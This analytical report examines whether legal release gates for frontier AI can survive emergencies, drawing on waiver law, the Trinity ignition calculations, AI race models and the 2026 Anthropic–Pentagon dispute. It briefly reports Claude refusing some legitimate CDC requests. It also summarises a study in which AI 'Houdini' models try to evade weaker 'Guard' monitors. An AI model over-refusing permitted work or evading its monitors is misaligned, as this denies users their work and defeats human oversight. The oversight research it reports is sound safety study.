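Other broad waiver laws require more of a record for judges to review. Under the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency must waive its rules on toxic substances if the president finds this necessary for national defence. The agency cannot refuse, just as the Endangered Species Committee claimed in 2026 that it could not. But the agency must keep a written record of the basis for the waiver, which a judge can examine in private.

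### Exclusive-means clauses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 had an exclusive-means clause when President Bush bypassed the Act in 2001. His lawyers relied partly on Congress's authorisation of military force, which did not mention surveillance. In 2008 Congress added an express-reference rule, under which only a statute that expressly authorises electronic surveillance can create another route. The two clauses work better together because the second rules out relying on a statute that does not mention surveillance.

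An exclusive-means clause can't remove a power that the Constitution gives the president, and Bush's lawyers claimed he had such a power. But the clause does weaken a president's position in court. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the 1952 steel seizure case that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. If a statute just omits a waiver clause, judges may have to guess what Congress wanted.

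Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act combines both clauses. The July text from the U.S. House makes the Act's emergency orders the exclusive means by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law counts as authority unless it expressly refers to the section. An order that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue. The 1978 Act relies more on criminal penalties, which the government's own prosecutors would have to seek.

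The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so an official could try to avoid the 45-day limit by citing another reason, such as foreign access to American technology. The developer would then have to prove that this reason was a pretext.

The clause also doesn't prevent the president from urging a developer to release a model early. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the Act lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model.

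A gate statute could reverse the clause and make its own procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to allow a release before the core checks were complete. Any other permission would be void and would not protect the developer from penalties. Finding someone who can sue would be harder, because nobody has a personal right to have an AI model tested in the way that the troops had a right to refuse an injection. A rival developer that had waited 30 days for its own review might qualify. It could argue that an unlawful early release had taken away customers, and American courts often accept lost business as an injury.

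### Is a total bar safer?

A total ban on waivers protects the public from officials who would waive the tests, and it also protects officials from pressure to do so. On the evening of day 12, an energy secretary who has no power to waive the tests can truthfully tell the grid operators so. An official who has that power must defend every refusal, and will be blamed if people die in the blackout. A ban also avoids arguments about whether a particular crisis is serious enough to justify a waiver.

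The main objection is that governments will abandon a total ban on waivers in the first hard case, and the rest of the gate with it. *TVA v. Hill* supports only the first part of this, since Congress created an override within five months of the decision but kept the rest of the Endangered Species Act. Officials may also decide in advance to disobey. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. It held that killing innocent passengers to save others violated human dignity, which even a constitutional amendment cannot override. The next year the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if there were no other way to protect the public.

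Defenders of waivers add that an open exception is better than a secret redefinition. The torture memoranda support this argument, because officials had no lawful waiver to ask for. The anthrax case counts against it, because the president could have waived consent with a signature, yet the government spent years arguing that the vaccine was already approved. If a waiver is politically damaging to a president, officials may still look for an easier way around the rule, and if it is easy to grant, it may become routine, as it did at the border.

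Whether to forbid waivers depends on how likely repeal is and how often officials would use a waiver. Suppose developers submit ten covered models a year, and a total bar creates a 5% chance each year that Congress will permanently abolish the gate, starting with the next year's models. Over ten years, an average of about 20 of the 100 models would escape review. Two waivers a year would let through the same number. If officials would use a waiver only once a decade, allowing waivers would let far fewer models through. But the waived models would probably be unusually dangerous, because the capabilities that make a model useful in an emergency can also be used to cause one.

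The Covenant's structure suggests a compromise. Most of a gate's tests could be waived under strict conditions. The law would forbid waivers only for the tests of whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons, and for the full review before a developer publishes a model's weights. A short list gives Congress fewer reasons to repeal the ban. The statute would also have to define these tests and their pass marks, and delay any change to them for several months, so that officials could not get around the ban by redefining the tests.

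In the grid case, this bar might not delay the model's release. If the reviewers ran the weapons tests first, they would have finished them before the attack on day 12. But if the developer had submitted the model on the morning of the attack, the operators would have had to manage without it until those tests were complete, even if people died in the meantime.

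## What did the ignition calculations before the Trinity test achieve as a safety check?

A ban on waivers protects safety checks that the law already requires. But no law required the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, to find out whether their first bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They investigated anyway, during the war, and concluded that it could not. On 16 July 1945 they exploded the bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity.

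### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on a design for a fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, also hoped to use the bomb's heat to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. He then asked whether the same heat could start fusion in nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world. The physicists had a similar worry about hydrogen in the sea.

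J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to Michigan to raise the question with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile another member, Hans Bethe, worked out a first answer. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Bethe said Compton never saw the calculation.

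Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory. References survive to an unpublished 1943 report by him and Teller. Bethe said that by the time of Trinity he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and worried only that a part he had helped design would fail.

The evidence was weaker than his confidence suggests. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in Michigan that experiments would be necessary, yet before Trinity nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the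 time, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

### Why the air does not burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only in extremely hot air, where they collide fast enough. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, which heats nearby nuclei and could make them fuse too. But hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. The burning spreads only if fusion releases energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

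Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known by its number, LA-602. They called the ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy release

If it is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

The three had no measured fusion rate, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted about as often as their size could allow and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was smallest, at about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 MeV (roughly 116 billion degrees Celsius), where fusion would have had to release energy 60% faster than their deliberately high estimate to match the losses.

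No bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the safety margin narrows to a factor of 1.6. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees, less than 1/100,000 of that. According to LA-602, reaching the dangerous range would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the Trinity device was a sphere about 1.5 metres across. In such a large fireball, X-rays would also hit hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

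Bethe added a check that did not depend on the nitrogen calculation. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, which are far hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements reacted easily, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He admitted this was only supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins, leaving open a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way than the calculations covered. It says that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

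The report is dated 14 August 1946, almost 13 months after Trinity, and by then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. Its reasoning probably resembles that used during the war, but its figures do not show what safety margin the physicists knew of in July 1945.

Later work supported the conclusion. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, and the measured rate was lower than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke note that the laboratory did not directly tell the experimenters what the measurements were for. In 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory ran a computer simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air, again with exaggerated fusion rates. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

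### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, American bomb designers made a serious mistake in another fusion calculation. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of six megatons and got 15, according to a caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing more tritium and releasing more neutrons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

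LA-602 was more cautious because it assumed the worst about the reactions it considered. But that protects only against errors about those reactions, and the Bravo designers went wrong by leaving one out. Even a calculation that finds a catastrophe impossible therefore leaves the risk that the argument is wrong. If experts make a decisive error in one of every 1,000 such arguments, and one in 1,000 of those errors hides a real catastrophe, the remaining risk is one in a million. Those inputs are invented, and no record shows that anyone at Los Alamos made such an estimate.

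### The "three in a million" threshold

Many accounts of Trinity say that Compton set a numerical limit. The story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

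According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The article also casts doubt on how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The physicist Adrian Kent thinks Compton probably did give her the figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that Compton seems never to have corrected the article, although it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. But Kent finds nothing in LA-602 that anyone could use to derive a probability. When he asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

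Compton most likely gave Buck a number that nobody had calculated. Later writers have not copied it consistently. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of the original figure.

If Compton did consider a three-in-a-million chance acceptable, he was accepting an expected loss of roughly 7,000 of the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting future generations. Kent used the same method to criticise the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1999, physicists had described an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but he understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper. He wants scientists and the public to agree on acceptable risks well before an experiment,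 and experts with no stake in it to join the debate.

### Would a bad answer have stopped the test?

The ignition check clearly meets one of the three conditions for a check that held, because physicists carried it out during the emergency. The people in charge followed the result, but it allowed them to do what they already wanted. Whether the check could have ended in a refusal is uncertain.

Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and that the bomb must never be made without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or sea. But he was a participant writing 11 years after the test, and nobody had put such a rule in writing at the time. Work on the bomb also continued while the physicists were still studying the question.

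By July 1945 a refusal would have been much harder. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, insisted on 16 July because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, a postponement would have sent Truman into the first day of talks without knowing whether he had a working bomb. At the test site, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. The joke annoyed Groves at first, but he later decided it had calmed people.

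Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and Compton's conduct elsewhere suggests that he might not have welcomed an outsider. In December 1942 his team started the first nuclear reactor beneath a sports stadium at the University of Chicago. He knew that a runaway reaction could be a disaster for the city, but did not tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Compton could justify this by saying that Hutchins, a lawyer, could not judge the physics, but he avoided asking because he expected a refusal. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes him as saying of Hutchins that "the only answer he could have given would have been—No."

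The Manhattan Project kept the ignition check partly because a few theorists who already had security clearance could do it on paper. Secrecy was therefore no obstacle, and the test did not have to wait.

Igniting the atmosphere would also have killed everyone who could order the test, including Groves and Truman, and their families. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said even Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea that a chain reaction might consume the Earth, although Nautilus says Germany neglected its bomb project for other reasons. People at Trinity took less care over risks to others. Fallout from the test landed on New Mexico ranches whose residents had received no warning.

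### A "Compton constant" for AI

Some AI researchers want developers to make a similar calculation before they build systems that far exceed human abilities. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of such a system. The paper gives Compton's threshold as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure.

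One study examined whether weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini hid a flaw in a computer program and the Guard had to find it. The researchers used the results to estimate how a chain of supervisors would perform, with each model checking a slightly stronger one. They assumed an overall ability gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%. The estimated chance that supervision would succeed was 51.7% for a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three, and it fell further against stronger systems.

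The main objection to the comparison is that loss of control has no equivalent of the physics in LA-602. Konopinski and his colleagues could use the size of a nucleus to calculate an upper limit on the fusion rate, and known nuclear masses to calculate one on the energy release. Nobody has a comparable limit on what a future model could do, or a law that links skill in a game to behaviour in the world. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping. They point out that regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one death per 100,000 hours of flight. But aviation regulators can check their limit against data from millions of flights, whereas an AI developer might not get a second attempt.

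A rough estimate at least exposes its assumptions to criticism, unlike a developer's private confidence. That is a good reason to publish such estimates, but a rough estimate should not be enough for an AI system to pass a release gate.

LA-602's worst-case approach is easier to transfer. In the grid case, reviewers could assume the model is hostile and highly skilled, and ask whether it could do serious damage through the connections and passwords the engineers plan to give it. They would not need to predict the model's intentions, but they could still overlook a route out, as the Bravo designers overlooked lithium-7.

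The grid review also lacks the two conditions that helped keep the ignition check from being skipped. The remaining tests would take 18 days while homes and hospitals had no power, and an energy secretary who skipped the tests might suffer no more than anyone else if attackers later misused the model.

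## Can any legal gate bind a state that fears for its survival?

A blackout is a serious emergency, but the country will survive it. Sceptics of legal gates have a worse case in mind, in which leaders believe that waiting for a review could lose them a war. Suppose the attack on the grid is the start of an invasion, and on day 12 the generals want the unreviewed model to defend the army's networks. The sceptical argument has three steps:

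1. A state that faces a mortal threat will do whatever its leaders think survival requires.
2. Courts and legislatures will not stop them, because they know less, move more slowly and are frightened too.
3. A legal gate therefore holds only when the government has little reason to break it, which is when the gate does not matter.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer gave a moral version of the first step. He argued that in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, a government may override even the ban on killing civilians. The danger must be close, as terrible as a Nazi conquest of Europe, and impossible to resist in any other way. Walzer thought this might excuse the British bombing of German cities while Britain had no other means of striking back. But he thought the emergency had passed by the time the bombing was heaviest,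 and he condemned the later raids, so his main example also shows an exception continuing after the reason for it had ended.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue for the second step in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). In a crisis, legislators hand the president broad powers within days, and judges defer until the danger has passed. The Supreme Court deferred in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), when it upheld the army's removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Posner and Vermeule think presidents are still restrained, but mostly by elections, public opinion and the need to be believed, and only a little by statutes.

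### Where the argument is weak

A court stopped a wartime seizure in 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills on the eve of a strike. The defence secretary swore that a stoppage would endanger national security. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do this. He gave the mills back at once, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

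However, the Korean War did not threaten the existence of the United States, and Congress had given Truman another way to delay the strike. *Youngstown* therefore shows only that courts do not always give way in wartime. The case also took nearly eight weeks, during which the government held the mills. Truman could still return them after the ruling, but nobody could recall a model's weights once they were published.

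The first step is also weak because it depends on what leaders think survival requires, and they are often wrong. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the project carried on. In *Korematsu*, government lawyers withheld intelligence that contradicted the army's account of the threat, and a federal court threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction for that reason in 1983. A gate that makes officials write down their evidence is most useful when the threat is imaginary. Leaders cannot tell in advance whether a threat is real, which is a reason to have a quick check.

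Delay and publicity can also change a decision when the objector has no power to forbid it. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of President Bush's secret surveillance programme as lawful, and Bush renewed the programme without the department's signature. Acting Attorney General James Comey and FBI Director Robert Mueller then prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme and suspended the bulk collection of internet records. The surveillance court allowed that collection to resume in July, so the objection stopped it for only a few months. But Bush gave way less than three years after the attacks of September 2001, and he did so through the mechanism Posner and Vermeule describe, because the resignations would have been a political disaster.

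The third step does not follow even if the first two are sound. Suppose officials want to release a model early in ten emergencies, and only one of them threatens the state's survival. A gate that fails in that one but holds in five of the others has still stopped five early releases. The sceptic is still right that the one failure might do more damage than all the rest.

### A model of the race

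Fear of a rival can weaken a gate long before a war. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), shows how with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

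A team gets 1 point if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams choose once and cannot negotiate.

Suppose team A leads team B by 0.3, both know it, and *e* is 0.6. If A chooses a safety of 0.7, B can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning this way is worth almost 0.4 points to B and losing is worth 0.28, so B cuts its safety. A expects this and lowers its own safety to 0.5. B would now have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.2 it gets by losing, so it stops competing. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

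| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety, with a lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

Extra rivals usually raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities vary between 0 and 1 and nobody knows anyone's, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams face 80%. Knowledge can also raise the risk, which averages 67% for the two teams once they can see each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, finding that rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability but cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. Some emergency triggers would require comparing a rival's model with the one under review, which could have either effect.

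### When the danger falls on the racer too

This model already assumes that a disaster leaves everyone with a payoff of zero, including the team that caused it. If a disaster hurt only the rival, a team would lose nothing by cutting corners, and every team would choose zero safety. The teams take precautions only because they share the danger, but sharing it does not stop them from racing.

The result depends on how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −2, then *e* is one-third, and the leader in the table would choose a safety of 0.9. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two states that must each either race towards superintelligence or pause, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none.

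Suppose, using invented odds, that two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, and that a state racing against one that pauses has a 90% chance. Defeat is worth 0. If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice only when the catastrophe is less than about twice as bad as victory is good. If the rival races, racing is better until the catastrophe is about 22 times as bad. Between those two values, each state would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because both states want the same outcome but neither dares to pause first.

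*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that rivals may race however large the catastrophe would be. Under the invented odds, for example, pausing while the rival races lowers the overall risk only from 15% to 13.5%, because the rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. If pausing did not lower the risk at all, the size of the catastrophe would not affect the choice.

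*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that one state's decision to race makes others more likely to race, so a state that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed will overestimate the benefit of racing. Roussel and colleagues think leaders are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, citing expert statements and opinion polls. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Peacetime polls are also weak evidence of how a cabinet would act under attack.

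Fear for survival can support a gate as well as defeat it. Leaders who believe a model could destroy their own country have the same selfish reason to finish the tests as the physicists had before Trinity.

### What restrained armies before

Germany and the Allies had poison gas in the Second World War, and neither side used it on the battlefields of Europe, although Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas in war. But in 1940 Britain, a party to the Protocol, planned to use mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. In 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it partly because Germany would retaliate. Italy, another party, had used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it,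 used gas in China.

Deterrence explains this pattern better than law does, but the law probably helped indirectly. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the ban and public revulsion marked gas as illegitimate, and that armies that disliked it were poorly prepared to use it. Even if a general wants to use a forbidden weapon in a crisis, the troops may not have trained with it.

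A state can secretly break a ban that nobody can check, as the Soviet Union did after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1975 and had no inspection system. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. Some of the programme's scientists had believed the United States was cheating too, although it had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

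In 1962 President Kennedy ordered a physical control for American nuclear weapons in Europe, coded locks meant to prevent an allied army or a rogue officer from using one without a code from higher command. The locks limit who can fire a weapon, but do not restrain a president who has the codes. They also depend on the people who run them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies.

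Using the 60 Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 required both British and American consent. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Neither government could use the missiles alone without seizing the other's key. The American cruise missiles that arrived in Britain in 1983 had no British key, and Britain relied on an understanding that any use would be a joint decision.

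| Case | Law | Mutual threat | Physical control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas on European battlefields | Ban on use | Strong | None | No use, though Britain planned for it |
| Soviet biological weapons | Ban on possession, without inspections | Weak | None | Secret breach for years |
| Coded nuclear locks | Presidential order | Not the purpose | Strong against anyone without the code | No known unauthorised use |
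| Thor missiles in Britain | Agreement between governments | Not between the key holders | Two keys | Never tested by an order to fire |

None of these cases shows a law alone stopping a government that believed its survival was at stake. The Thor arrangement comes closest to a gate that a frightened government could not open alone, because another state held the second key. But neither government ever tried to fire the missiles over the other's objection, so nobody knows how long the second key would have prevented a launch.

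### The American military and AI in 2026

The United States moved away from outside control of military AI in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A company may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not make clear whether a company could also shut a system down with approval, but the official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the same condition to disabling and degrading a system.

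Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law permits. They can make exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two White House advisers within 30 days. These rules always apply, so officials can rely on them without declaring an emergency.

The policy has a good reason behind it, since soldiers could die if a company switched off a system mid-mission, even with good intentions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. But several safeguards for an emergency release depend on the developer being able to cut off access. If the generals receive the model under NSPM-11, the developer will be unable to do so when the waiver expires or the model fails a late test. The government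 would need its own means of cutting off access, and a reviewer outside the military chain of command would need the power to use it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested a different kind of restraint, the limits a supplier sets on use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. According to the undisputed facts in an order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the models.

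On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without the restrictions. He chose the label. Judge Rita Lin found the two threats hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label meant treating it as a danger. Hegseth never used the Act, so its reach over AI models remains untested.

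Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, in a parallel case under a different statute. In April the court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The September majority found "ample support" for the label, partly because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the company's motives did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge did not think the statute covered a contractor that openly enforces its own limits.

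The two courts were partly considering different kinds of control. Lin relied on the undisputed fact that Anthropic cannot access Claude once the military has installed it. The appeals court worried about how Anthropic might design the model beforehand. Restrictions built in before delivery can block a government user's requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

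The April decision supports the sceptic's claim that judges defer in wartime, and Lin's ruling counts against it. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the military obey Anthropic's limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers. A supplier's refusal can stop the military from using its product for a given purpose, but not from using the product of a competitor that agrees.

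The punishment may also discourage other developers from refusing. In October, 17 former security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could get it blacklisted, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

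### Making the gate mutual

A government could more easily keep its gate shut if it knew its rival's was shut too. Some AI companies have clauses that let them relax safeguards when a competitor does, and a mutual gate would remove that excuse. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

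*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses what such an agreement would need. In its model, two firms, which could also stand for two countries, keep advancing a technology that may destroy them both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because whoever stops there knows that the other will notice and stop too. That point may still carry considerable risk. If news travels slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain, and they always do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring can make things worse for a time, because it tempts each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

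The pace of AI releases makes it hard to catch violations in time. If inspectors took six months to discover that a rival had resumed releasing unreviewed models, a laboratory releasing one every 49 days, this year's median pace, could already have launched three.

Talks between the United States and China have not got as far as inspection. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that after a meeting between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Officials could use such a channel to ask whether a suspicious attack was deliberate, which could help keep either country from misjudging a threat, but it gives neither country a say over the other's AI releases.

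Another approach is to make losing less frightening. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model. If every team pledges half the prize to causes that it values almost as much as winning (a donation enmity of 0.2), an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.56. The leader with an advantage of 0.3 would then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. States would find this harder than companies, because they cannot easily give away half of a military advantage.

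Hardware could make a mutual gate harder to break. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that advanced chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors its full training history, and they would rerun parts of it to check that the results match the chips' records. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes chips that work only with a valid licence. A licence that needed signatures from two governments and expired every month would resemble the two keys on the Thor missiles.

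Several pieces are missing:

- The advanced chips already in data centres were not built for this, and replacing them would take years.
- No chip has been shown to resist a government that owns it and has months to take it apart in its own laboratory.
- Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about, and a country that makes its own chips may hide some.
- Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a ban on release is harder to verify than a ban on training.
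- Each side would have to prove what its chips were doing without revealing its models or military secrets.
- The two governments would also need a shared test of which models are too dangerous to release.

A Chinese key to an American military system would also conflict with NSPM-11, which forbids giving an adversary any power to prevent the system's use. Negotiators could exempt military models, but those are the ones each side fears most. In the grid case, the rival that holds the second key may be the country attacking the grid. A mutual gate would therefore have to let each government use a model defensively without the other's consent, but only on a few sealed computers and for a few days. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the government had stayed within those limits.
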